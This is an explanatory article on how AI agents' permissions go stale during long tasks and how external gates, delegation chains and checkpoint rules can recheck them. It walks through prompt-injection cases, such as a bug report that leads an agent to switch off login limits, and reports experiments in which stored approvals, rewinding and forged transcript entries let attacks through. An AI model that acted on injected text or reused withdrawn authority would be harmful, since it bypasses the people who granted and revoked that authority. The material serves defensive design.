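# Re-checking an AI agent's authorization before each next phase of work

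## Why permission given at the start of a task can fail later

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work towards a goal over many steps, operating other software along the way. Often a person decides what the agent may do only once, before the work begins, and the agent then runs on that decision for hours or days. The facts behind the decision can change during that time. For example, a manager cancels the job, a security team tightens a rule, an access token expires, or the agent takes in a stranger's text along with its instructions. A *phase* is a stretch of work with one kind of consequence, such as reading or publishing. Re-checking authorization means confirming, before the next phase, that the permission still holds. A *continuation gate* is a check outside the model that must pass before the next phase can run.

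### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers let it act by describing tools to it, such as a database query, a file editor or a command that deploys software. When the model outputs a structured request for one of those tools, a surrounding program runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then produces either another request or a final answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a loop in which the model "never runs anything on its own". Because the request and the operation are separate steps, an authorization check can be placed between them.

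The service an agent calls, such as a code host or a payment system, usually requires proof of access. So the surrounding program attaches a *credential*, a token or key that proves the agent's identity or its delegated access. Many agents connect to their tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The protocol mainly uses OAuth, an older standard for issuing access tokens, to authorize these connections, according to Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

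The *principal* behind a credential is the person, organisation or program whose authority the agent is using. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the principal "the unit of accountability", and the principal is still responsible when something goes wrong. A *grant* is a recorded permission from a principal for stated actions on stated resources. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish it from an approval, which is an explicit yes to one sensitive operation or to a wider grant. A *policy* is the set of rules that an organisation or a resource owner imposes on everyone's grants. People easily confuse the grant with the credential, but the credential can still give access after the permission has ended.

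An *effect* is a lasting change outside the agent. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) includes examples such as updating an account, sending a message, writing to a code repository and deploying software. The *sink* is the component that makes the effect happen, and it is the last place where the system can prevent the change.

Security engineers also separate the component that decides from the component that enforces. In NIST's glossary, a policy decision point evaluates the applicable policies to reach a decision, and a policy enforcement point carries out that decision when a request arrives. A company might run the first as a central authorization service and build the second into its deployment server. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, warns against merging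 the two. Doing so exposes the deciding component to malformed requests and makes it impossible to tell from the records what the system decided and what it merely let through. A continuation gate needs both components, because without enforcement the agent could ignore the decision.

### Older ideas behind the gate

This problem is older than AI. The first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles, two of which matter most for agents.

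*Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Checking is slow, so designers like to save the result of an earlier check and reuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about this practice and insisted that the system must update saved results when authority changes. An approval given at the start of a task is one such saved result.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" credits E. Glaser with suggesting *fail-safe defaults* in 1965. Under this principle, a system denies access unless it finds a reason to allow it. The paper argues that this makes design mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse, and someone soon complains, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed. Applying the same principle to a check that cannot finish means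 refusing access, which engineers call *failing closed*. Allowing access in that case is called *failing open*.

Saltzer and Schroeder also considered what should happen when an owner revokes a user's access to a file while the user has it open. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off immediately may be badly disruptive. They concluded that provisions for changing permissions matter at least as much as how permissions are first set.

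Park and Sandhu addressed this problem in their 2004 paper on usage control, *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*. They observed that classic access control checks a request before access begins and then lets the access run without further checks. Their model decides whether a right exists when someone tries to use it, and can keep checking during use, either continuously or at intervals. In one of their examples, a system keeps looking for a revocation and ends access as soon as it finds one, though they noted that this was rare in practice. Permission can also change through use, as when a reader spends prepaid credit on a book, or because of conditions unrelated to the reader or the book, such as a security alert.

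Park and Sandhu's examples mostly involve one continuing access, such as playing a piece of music. An agent's task involves several different accesses under one grant of permission, and the most consequential one often comes last.

### One task and five ways to lose permission

The following case is an illustration. At nine in the morning a maintainer at a software company tells a coding agent to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it to production, the live system that customers use. The bug report came from an outsider with no role in the company. The maintainer's grant covers the code repository, the test servers and one release. The agent reads the report, edits the code and starts a test run that lasts until one o'clock. The tests pass, and publishing is the only phase left. (Santos-Grueiro put real agents through much the same sequence, from bug fix to publication.)

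Suppose the agent added a step to the release plan, switching off the limit on login attempts, because the outsider's report claimed that the fix works only with that change. The maintainer asked only for a release, and nobody else with the standing to request the added step did so. The step therefore fails the condition of *origin authorization*, which requires each step to trace back to a principal entitled to ask for it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that has to email a report. The agent may use a trusted directory to find the address of the recipient whom the grant permits. A request in a document to send a copy to someone else would be a new disclosure, and the document's presence in the agent's context does not authorize it.

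Permission can also fail when the plan is what the maintainer wanted but the package contains code the agent copied from an attachment to the bug report. Systems can track this influence with *taint*, a label recording that an untrusted or sensitive source has influenced data or an agent's context. The agent had to read the report to fix the bug, so any fix will carry some taint, and a rule against all taint would end the task. *Taint acceptability* is the condition that the rules allow data with those labels to influence this step. For example, the rules may allow the copied code on a test server but not in production.

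Permission can also fail because the deployment token lasted two hours and expired during the tests. *Credential validity* means that the token or key is genuine, unexpired and usable for the service and action in question.

The rules may also change during the task. The maintainer's approval is enough at nine, but at noon the security team starts requiring a second reviewer for any release that touches login code, as this one does. At one o'clock, the release still needs that second reviewer. *Policy currency* is the condition that the decision to proceed is based on the rules now in force.

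The maintainer may also withdraw permission to publish at half past twelve, after learning that another team is about to ship a better fix. The token still works because nobody has told the deployment server about the withdrawal. *Revocation status* is the condition that no one entitled to withdraw the grant or the credential has done so. Santos-Grueiro describes a similar deployment in which the package and its destination stay the same after the withdrawal, so a check on the package's version passes and the service reports success.

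Each of these conditions is a *predicate*, which the gate evaluates as true, false or unknown. Any one of them can fail while the other four hold. A deployment server that checks only the token will stop when the token has expired, but it will still publish if one of the other four conditions has failed.

These five predicates are a synthesis of access-control theory and the agent-authorization work of 2025 and 2026. No standard or single paper lists them together, and the agent-authorization work organizes the problem differently. Santos-Grueiro requires five things at the moment of the effect: a live grant, current facts, finished prerequisites, an exact match between the approved effect and the one about to happen, and an execution path that nobody has cancelled. Bucci and colleagues list five ways delegated authority can fail, including authority without proper bounds and authority that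 leaves no verifiable record. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends rechecking policy, authority, revocation and scope immediately before a merge or deployment. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an authorization carries version numbers so that the enforcement point can reject an outdated one. NIST had not settled the matter by February 2026, when Booth and colleagues were asking the public how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action and whether policies can change when an agent's context does.

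None of the five predicates explicitly covers Santos-Grueiro's exact match, although all five depend on it. If the agent swaps the package after it passes the gate, the five answers describe a different release from the one going out. The predicates also don't measure how much of a permission has been used. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two other agents, each with a limit of one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two items.

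### Authorization decay

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) use the term *authorization decay* for the general problem of valid authority becoming stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on. They point out that a call that was valid as the first step may be invalid as the fiftieth. By then, the task may be complete, the user may have changed the instructions, the object may have become more sensitive, or something may have corrupted the agent's context. Expiry dates on tokens solve only part of the problem. A token can outlast its task, or it can expire halfway through, and a routine renewal then restores access without anyone re-establishing what it was for.

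The terminology is not settled, and related terms refer to different problems. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "authorization drift" for cases where an agent goes beyond what the user authorized, even though the permission itself has not changed. In its example, a user asks an assistant to look up free times in a calendar, and the assistant also searches related emails and sends a rescheduling message. The existing tool permissions allow every call, but the user authorized only the lookup. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) covers cases where the context changes after the user gives consent. It examined how eight production agents handle authorization, and showed on three agent systems that old consent remained exploitable after such a change. Matching consent to actions more finely reduced the exposure but did not eliminate it.

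An agent's permission can become outdated without an attack. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, traces this to ordinary events, such as a delay in updating the access system after a team's membership changes.

Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen security advisories from three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the agent did. The sample is small and includes only flaws that vendors found and fixed. Still, it suggests that a gate should compare the next step with the original grant, because checking only for changes since the start would miss the larger group.

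### Why the gate sits outside the model

Surapani and colleagues argue that writing all these rules into a model's instructions, or training the model to follow them, does not create an enforcement point. They accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorized actions. But this compliance is probabilistic, nobody can verify it against every hostile input, and it leaves no record of a decision for an auditor. They add that training rewards a proxy for what the designers wanted, and agents sometimes satisfy the proxy while defeating its purpose, so an agent's own objective is a poor substitute for a principal's permission.

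Another, simpler reason is that the facts that determine whether permission still holds are mostly outside the model's context. In the illustration, the withdrawal is recorded in the company's approval system, while the model's context still contains the nine o'clock approval. Even a perfectly obedient model would publish, and the five models in Santos-Grueiro's tests mostly went ahead when no signal of a change reached them.

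A permission check outside the model helps only if the agent can't bypass it. Tallam cites an evaluation of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On deliberately ambiguous cases, the system had a false-negative rate of 81%, and 36.8% of state-changing actions never reached its classifier. The agent made those changes through file edits, so a more accurate classifier would still have missed them.

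Surapani and colleagues find that a check close to the model has more of the task's context but less power to stop an action, while a check close to the resource has less context but more power. For example, a check beside the coding agent could establish that the login change came from the outsider's report. The deployment server can refuse the change, but it may receive only a package and a working token. Surapani and colleagues therefore favour several layers of checks, with the service confirming the final operation.

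More checks are not always safer, because they can lead people to grant the kind of standing permission that goes stale. Surapani and colleagues warn that when re-authorization means asking a person, asking too often causes fatigue, and tired people give broad "remember my approval" grants.

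## Which events should trigger a new check

A continuation gate could run before every action, between phases, or whenever something relevant changes. For the coding agent that fixes a bug and publishes the fix, the first schedule could mean hundreds of checks and the second two or three, while the third would require a check only after a change such as the agent gaining a new tool. Each schedule misses something that another would catch.

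### What each schedule misses and costs

Checking authorization before every action leaves the least time for it to become outdated. Automatic checks add some delay, while asking a person each time soon tires them. Even constant checking can miss a change if each check only compares the call with a rule. Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that most tool policies establish whether a rule permits a call, but not whether the rule still suits the agent making it. An agent that has gained new memories and a subagent can pass every check against a rule that the user approved before those changes.

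Checking authorization at phase boundaries ties an agent's permissions to its current work. Santos-Grueiro's *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that must carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and a test runner. A system called PORTICO refuses the agent's request for packaging notes, which the task never needs. PORTICO gives the agent access to the second file for the subtask that needs it, and withdraws that access when the subtask ends.

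Checking only at phase boundaries requires someone to define the phases, and the gate must detect each boundary without relying on the agent's report. It also misses anything that happens within a phase. If publishing means updating forty servers in turn and authorization is withdrawn after the third, the withdrawal goes unnoticed until the phase ends.

Checking only when something changes avoids needless checks, but a designer has to decide which changes count. Zhang and Zhang compare two simple options. Tying the grant to a hash, a fingerprint of the agent's exact state, catches every change but rejects many harmless ones. Tying it to the tool manifest, the list of tools available to the agent, causes fewer interruptions but misses changes to memory, subagents, safeguards and the phase of the task. The manifest can also stay the same when a tool on it starts calling a different remote service.

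These weaknesses are a reason to combine the triggers. A program can check the current facts before each action takes effect, a phase boundary can reset how much authority the agent has, and a relevant change can suspend that authority.

### Authorization continuity

Zhang and Zhang use the term *authorization continuity* for the problem of when an existing grant stays valid as the agent or its circumstances change. They define the agent as the model together with its instructions, memory, tools and subagents. In their framework, a grant fixes an *effect ceiling*, an initial *active authority* and a *transition envelope*.

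The ceiling, $B$, is the set of all effects the grant can ever permit. Each effect has a type and a resource, such as an update to a particular repository. The active authority, $P_t$, is the part of the ceiling in force at time $t$. The envelope lists the kinds of change after which the grant may remain valid.

As the work proceeds, the surrounding software proposes a new active authority, $P_t^{\text{prop}}$, and a monitor outside the agent applies one rule:

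$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

The intersection removes anything in the proposal that lies outside the ceiling. The monitor always accepts a reduction. Any other change, including swapping one permission for another, needs the kind of evidence the grant specifies. Only a new grant from the user can replace $B$.

In the bug-fix example, $B$ might contain editing the repository, running code on the test servers and making one release. During editing, $P_t$ might contain only editing the repository. Passing tests might later justify adding the release to $P_t$. If the software then proposed the release together with access to the customer database, the monitor would keep the release and remove the database access.

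The envelope applies independently of the ceiling. The monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action if any change since the grant falls outside the envelope, even if the active authority is still within $B$. For example, switching to another company's model may add no new effects, but the user may have approved only the original provider.

Zhang and Zhang don't raise the ceiling on an agent's authority for good performance, because the evidence of that performance often comes from the same session that would gain the authority. An agent under an attacker's influence might fake a record of passing tests, but it could gain at most the whole of $B$, which the user has already accepted. A guarantee tighter than $B$ requires evidence that the agent cannot produce, such as an independent audit or a person's countersignature.

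Evidence also accumulates, so the agent's active authority tends to grow to the maximum allowed and stay there. Zhang and Zhang suggest dropping permissions that the agent has not used recently or since the last phase boundary. This reduces everyday exposure but doesn't strengthen the guarantee, because the agent can earn the permissions back.

### Changes that can make a grant stale

Zhang and Zhang sort the relevant changes, which they call mutations, into six classes.

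| Class | Examples | Why the old grant may not fit | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control state | New model, instructions, skill or lasting memory | Something different now selects the agent's actions | Re-examine the agent and continue only if the envelope allows the change |
| Capability | New tool, credential or network access; altered tool | The agent may be able to cause new effects | Recalculate active authority, then reduce it or request a narrow grant |
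| Delegation | New subagent or remote planner | The user never evaluated the system now acting | Give the subagent less authority and tie it to its subtask |
| Task or phase | From testing to committing, or from drafting to sending | The next action has different consequences | Use an explicit gate and authority limited to the phase |
| Trust context | A web page, email or tool output becomes a lasting instruction | An outsider may redirect the agent without a visible change to its tools | Track where content came from and review high-impact effects |
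| Enforcement | Changes to the sandbox, approval policy or logging | The safeguards behind the original grant may be weaker | Fail closed and require an update from outside the agent |

The classes overlap. For example, if an agent saves a stranger's advice as a standing rule, both its trust context and its control state change. Saving the advice can affect every later action, whereas reading it to answer one question may not matter. A change in one of these classes doesn't always require a new approval, since the envelope may already allow it.

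Phase changes show why monitoring the agent alone is not enough. Suppose the coding agent moves from testing a branch to pushing it to a remote repository. Its model, memory, tools and tool manifest stay exactly the same, but any plan that completes the new step must update the remote repository, which testing never required. A gate that runs only when the agent or its tools change would not run here.

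Zhang and Zhang define a step's *need* as the family of effect sets that would each allow at least one plan to complete the step. A new phase or a new tool can change that family. For example, a test runner that reports to a remote server adds network access to the minimum effects required, and replacing it with a local one removes that access. Replacing a plan that reads a local password with one that calls a remote service changes the need without making it larger or smaller.

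Permissions that stay fixed throughout the work will either block some tasks or be broader than most of the work requires. But a check can't simply grant whatever the current plan needs, because an attacker who changes the plan also changes what it needs. The maximum permissions therefore have to be set outside the plan.

### What the ceiling guarantees

The *non-amplification theorem* in Zhang and Zhang's paper shows that, under certain assumptions, changes to an agent cannot take its protected effects beyond the ceilings that the user issued. For an action $a$ under a single grant, the argument is a chain of inclusions:

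$$\text{Eff}(S_t,a) \subseteq \text{Req}(a) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B$$

$\text{Eff}(S_t,a)$ is the set of effects the action actually causes in state $S_t$, and $\text{Req}(a)$ is the set the monitor has verified as requested. The monitor enforces the second inclusion when it admits the action and the third when it applies the intersection rule. The first inclusion is harder to guarantee because an altered tool may do more than its call suggests.

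A fuller version of the theorem also covers subagents. It assumes that each action relies on exactly one grant, so that two narrow grants can't combine to justify something neither permits. It also needs five conditions on the running system:

- **Complete mediation:** every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor admitted.
- **A sound view:** the monitor's estimate of what the agent can cause leaves out no real possibility.
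- **Sound admission:** the monitor admits only actions that pass its checks.
- **Attenuating delegation:** a subagent never receives more authority than its parent, and the chain of subagents is finite.
- **Monitor integrity:** the agent can't alter the monitor, its stored grants or its log.

Zhang and Zhang show how the guarantee fails without the second condition. In their example, the agent's software loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs the permitted tests but sends their output to the new server. The monitor allows this because it applies its rules correctly to outdated information, and the agent can repeat the action without limit. Any gate that relies on being notified of changes has the same weakness.

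Even when every condition holds, the theorem limits individual effects and not the flow of information between them. An agent could read a secret under one permission and leak it in a message sent under another, with both effects staying within the ceilings. The theorem also doesn't establish that an action serves the user's purpose, and it offers little protection if the user sets $B$ too high.

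Choosing the envelope is difficult too. Adding a dependency and editing a configuration file may each be harmless, but together they may open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang call such combinations the main open problem in their model. They report no measurements, so it is unclear how often their gate would suspend an agent over a harmless change.

### Approvals that outlive their task

Existing products often keep approvals without tracking the changes that could make them stale. The researchers behind *When Consent Outlives Context* traced through source code what eight production coding agents store when a user approves an action. Four of them, Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode, save a rule that can allow later actions:

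- Codex stores the opening part of the command, and the rule still works in later sessions and other projects.
- Gemini CLI stores the command's name. Approval to run `chmod 644 note.txt`, which changes the access settings of one file, can therefore cover later `chmod` commands on other files.
- Goose stores only the tool's name, so lasting approval of one shell command approves the whole shell tool.
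- OpenCode stores the exact command and limits the rule to one project.

The other agents work differently. Cline and Continue keep configuration settings, OpenHands keeps permission within one conversation, and Aider stores a rule for refusing.

The researchers measured how quickly such rules accumulate. They took actions that would need approval on a fresh installation and counted how many would run without a new request for approval after some ordinary tasks. With Goose's rules, all would run after a single task. With Gemini CLI's, 12% would run after one task and 84% after 64. After 64 tasks, the share was only 12% for Codex and 11% for OpenCode.

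To test whether an attacker could exploit approvals left over from earlier, harmless tasks, the researchers ran each attack with and without them. They called this method *residual-authority replay*. A replay counted as successful only if the agent would otherwise have stopped for approval, the stored approval let the action through, and the intended harm followed.

One experiment used 508 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. The experiment added a layer around the benchmark's tools to imitate the products' rules for storing approvals. The researchers chose the earlier tasks in advance, without checking whether their approvals would help the attack. After 64 tasks, with approvals stored by tool name, attack success rose from zero to 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 27.9% for GPT-4.1, 23.5% for Qwen3-14B and 11.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.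 It reached 0.4% for Llama 3.3 70B and stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 5, both of which rarely attempted the harmful action. Attack success rose because the stored approvals let more of the attempts through, as models did not generally attempt more harmful actions as approvals accumulated.

The live test covered Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose on 55 cases built from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The researchers kept the approved action the same but changed something it depended on, such as a script's contents or the program that a command's name points to. Stored approvals raised attack success by 24.9 percentage points on average. In one case, the user's earlier approval covered running a benchmark script through the shell, and the researchers then added a line to the script that created a harmless marker file. Goose ran the altered script without asking, although it did ask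 when tested without the stored approval.

These comparisons count a request for approval as a stop, so they show how much protection is lost by relying on a stored approval when the person would have refused if asked again. A person who habitually agrees would gain less from being asked again.

In the AgentDojo experiment, tying approvals to the exact resource reduced attack success to between 1.2% and 3.9% for the four models most affected. Limiting approvals to the current task reduced it to zero, but the test's design guaranteed this result because every attack's goal was outside that task. Limiting approvals this way also makes users approve the same action again in each new task.

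Exact matching still misses the altered script because the command is the same. The researchers propose recording the facts the approval depended on and asking again when those facts change. A change-triggered gate therefore has to monitor the files and programs a command uses, as well as the agent.

### Resuming, restoring and forking

A long-running agent may save a *checkpoint*, a record of its state from which it can continue after a crash. *Restoring* a checkpoint returns the agent to that state, and *forking* starts a separate run from it. Both can accidentally bring back permission that has since been withdrawn. For example, the bug-fix agent might save a checkpoint at noon that includes its permission to publish. If the maintainer withdraws that permission at 12:30, restoring the checkpoint at 1:00 can bring it back.

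Research has paid less attention to this side of the problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found more research on accumulating and retrieving that state than on governing, recovering or giving it up.

Restoring a checkpoint returns an agent to an earlier state but does not undo changes in the outside world. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve checkpoint systems and found no general mechanism for rechecking every outside fact on which a restored state depends. In 198 of 1,735 benchmark runs on five of those systems (about 11%), an outside fact the checkpoint depended on had changed in a way that could affect the task. This count covers all such facts, not just permissions, so it does not show how often restoring a checkpoint brings back a withdrawn permission.

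One of their attacks shows how an agent can apply a valid approval to the wrong target. A user authorized Cline to set up mail forwarding on a test mailbox. The agent later selected the real mailbox for a read-only check, and a hostile service caused a failure. Restoring Cline's task history brought back the pending forwarding request, but the mail service still had the real mailbox selected. The agent repeated the request, and the mail service began forwarding real email.

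Single-use approvals have a similar weakness, which *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls "authority resurrection". In its example, an employee gets a single-use approval token from a manager to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. A service that checked only the token's signature accepted the reused token in both trials, while a service that kept its own list of used tokens rejected it. There were only two trials, but the mechanism is clear. The rewound agent no longer has a record of using the token, so that record has to be stored outside the agent. The paper also proposes a tool to intercept repeated actions after a restore, but it had not yet been built.

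That record must also work when several restarts happen at once. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) sets out a contract for workflow software in which a paused step can use an approval only once. In tests, the contract held when restarts came one after another, but when several processes resumed the same paused step together, the approved action usually ran once for each process. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in shared storage before acting, so that one proceeds and the others stop.

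Resetting an agent's permission mode when a session resumes is not enough. In tests of coding agents, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that resumed sessions did not inherit the earlier permission mode, but scheduled tasks persisted and a forged entry in the saved transcript loaded as a message from the user. A gate should therefore look up permission in a protected record, not in the restored conversation.

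A safer rule gives a restored agent only the authority that appears in both the checkpoint and the current records. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies this rule to forks and also keeps their authority within the task's ceiling. The system removes revoked, expired and limited-use grants and discards actions that were pending at the checkpoint. It is designed to check authorization again immediately before sending an action to an outside service. If a crash leaves it unclear whether an action happened, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not blindly repeat the action.

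A fork can also multiply authority that nobody has withdrawn, as delegation did in Zhou and Zhang's duplicate-purchase example. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent with a budget of 100 units that splits into two successors. If each inherits the full budget, together they can spend 200. Under the paper's protocol, the successors' budgets cannot total more than the original agent has left, and the original loses its authority at the moment the successors receive theirs.

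The protocol also treats a return to an older version as a new generation of the agent, which needs fresh authorization and does not get back any budget already used. Revoking an ancestor's authority blocks every descendant that depends on it at the descendant's next checked action, even if the descendant was offline during the revocation. Zhu and Wang's prototype returned the expected decision in all 64 test replays, but it does not verify the identity of its callers, so a real deployment would have to add that.

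Restored authority must also fit with what the agent has already done. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, obtains approval and authorizes payment to one supplier, then restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The paper's system consults a record that the agent can't modify, reuses the existing approval and blocks payment to the second supplier.

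The record has to link each restored call to the original action. Otherwise, the system could not tell whether a request to approve a purchase repeats the original request or is a new one. The system checks the record again just before the restore takes effect, because an action completed in the meantime can make a previously safe restore unsafe.

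## Origin authorization: tracing a step back to someone entitled to ask for it

The gate checks origin authorization by tracing a step back towards its source. In the bug-fix example, switching off the limit on login attempts traces back only to a stranger's bug report, so the gate blocks that step even if the agent has a tool for it and a working credential.

### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own authority to do something for a requester who has no right to it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also saved usage statistics in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination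 for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The operating system had correctly found that the compiler could write to that file. Hardy traced the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory. The compiler needed the user's authority for debugging output and its own for statistics, but it had no way to specify which one applied. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, references that identify a resource and carry permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over.

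An AI agent is in a similar position to the compiler. It may hold its own service credentials, a user's delegated token and separate permissions for each tool. Text from many sources influences which of these it uses and what it uses them on.

An instruction in a document shows only that someone wrote it. The writer may have no rights over the resource, and a writer who does have them has not necessarily granted them to this agent for this task. The same applies to text in a tool's result. A message from another agent can pass on authority, but only authority that the sender received and can show. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, therefore derive authority only from the user's authenticated message and trusted information about the request. Attachments, web pages, tool output, the assistant's earlier replies and its long-term memory can inform the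 plan but cannot authorize a step. (Whether such material may influence a step that the user did authorize is a matter of taint.)

A user can still tell an agent to follow the instructions in an attached manual. The authority then comes from the user's message and is limited to what the user may grant.

### Checking a chain of delegation

The agent that acts is often not the one the user addressed. A coordinating agent may pass work to a coding agent, which passes part of it to a testing agent. Surapani and colleagues describe a *transitive delegation problem*, in which the final action comes from an authenticated agent but has lost its connection to what the user authorized. A gate can restore that connection in four steps:

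1. **Find the root grant.** The gate looks for the recorded permission from which the chain began, and confirms that the principal could give it.
2. **Verify each link.** Every handover needs evidence that the previous holder made it. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that works back from the newest link to the root, checking each signature and whether anyone has revoked that link. It never relies on a saved result from an earlier check.
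3. **Confirm that each link only narrows authority.** In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding infrastructure computes each agent's permissions as the overlap between what the previous holder had and what the new agent's role allows. The agent has no part in the calculation.
4. **Test the requested action.** The action and its target must fall within the authority that remains at the end of the chain.

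In *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), Gallo turns the last two steps into a formal rule. A privilege is a pair $(o,r)$, meaning operation $o$ on resource $r$. The set $C_0$ contains the privileges that the principal selects for the task, and $C_i$ contains those that remain after link $i$. A link is valid only if there is evidence that the earlier step caused the later one, and if $C_{i+1} \subseteq C_i$. At the end of a valid chain, the system permits an operation only if

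$$(o,r) \in \bigcap_{i=0}^{n} C_i.$$

Suppose the maintainer's request passes through three links:

| Set | Holder | Privileges |
|---|---|---|
| $C_0$ | Maintainer's original grant | Edit the repository, run tests, publish the release |
| $C_1$ | Coordinating agent | Edit the repository, run tests, publish the release |
| $C_2$ | Coding agent | Edit the repository, run tests |
| $C_3$ | Testing agent | Run tests |

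Running tests is the only privilege that appears in all four sets. If a test log contains an instruction to publish immediately, the gate blocks the testing agent from doing so, because publishing is missing from $C_2$ and $C_3$. The gate blocks it even though the maintainer originally granted that privilege and the testing agent has found a working deployment token. The coding agent could not have passed on the right to publish either, because that would make $C_3$ larger than $C_2$ allows and invalidate the link. In a valid chain, each set is a subset of the one before it, so the intersection is the last set, and a privilege dropped at one link cannot return at a later one.

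$C_0$ covers what the principal is allowed to cause, which can include actions the principal isn't allowed to do personally. A bank customer is allowed to cause a payment without having access to the bank's systems, so a payment service that moves the money is a legitimate deputy. A program's own housekeeping, such as the compiler writing its statistics file, belongs to a separate chain that starts with the program.

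Gallo also shows that checking an agent's privileges isn't enough. If a decision depends only on whether the agent has privilege $(o,r)$, then two uses of that privilege always get the same answer, even when the user caused one and an attacker caused the other. The only options are to consider the cause of the action, stop programs from holding any authority of their own, or accept confused deputies. Gallo chooses the first because real services need their own privileges.

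The proof assumes that nobody can forge the evidence linking one step to the next, and it leaves the choice of evidence to implementers. Gallo's model also doesn't specify when an agent may start a new chain from its own, broader privileges. An agent under an attacker's influence could therefore start one by presenting an action as its own housekeeping.

### What counts as evidence of a link

Current web standards record delegation, but services can't rely on that record for this check. With OAuth token exchange, a service can trade one access token for another that works elsewhere. The new token can name the current actor in a field called `act`, with earlier actors nested inside it. But the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), includes earlier actors for information only and requires services to ignore them when deciding on access. This caution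 is reasonable because a dishonest agent may be able to combine valid tokens from two separate tasks into a false history, as *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller record. Each entry names the agent that delegated authority and the agent that received it. An entry can also state limits on the delegation and point to the person's original consent. The authorization server signs every entry, and the draft recommends that the delegating agent sign too, so that a compromised server can't forge a delegation on its own.

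This is one of many competing individual proposals. According to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, an IETF draft from July 2026, several dozen individual drafts dealt with some part of agent identity or delegation. Surapani and colleagues find that early designs preserve the chain and narrow it at each link, but they regard this agreement as an intuition shared by a few sources.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three ways of recording a chain of delegation across organizations. In two of them, only the receiving side authorizes a link, so someone who steals the receiver's key can add a false handover. The third also requires the delegating side's signature, which the thief doesn't have.

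Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested such evidence in a working prototype. Agent2Agent is a protocol that lets independently built agents exchange messages and tasks. In the prototype, a client starts a medical reimbursement claim, a patient's agent sets out what it authorizes, a hospital's agent validates the claim, and an insurer's agent decides on it. All the data were synthetic. The researchers ran the same claim in four configurations, each adding a layer to the one before:

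| Configuration | What it adds | Median processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No added protection | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| Caller context | A signed statement about the agent making the request | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| Authorization evidence | A protected record of the authorized claim and the path it should take | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| Signed requests | A new signature on every request between agents | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

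The times cover only local processing, without network delays.

The researchers then tried 15 attacks, including impersonating a sender, changing the amount or the beneficiary, adding an unauthorized agent to the path, and reusing old requests. The prototype rejected 14. In the successful attack, permission to approve the reimbursement was added to the permissions that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent. The path check compared the names and order of the agents with the expected path, but it did not check that the permissions at each link were no broader than those at the previous one. The researchers ran this attack against the path check alone, so it does not show that an outsider could get through the whole system.

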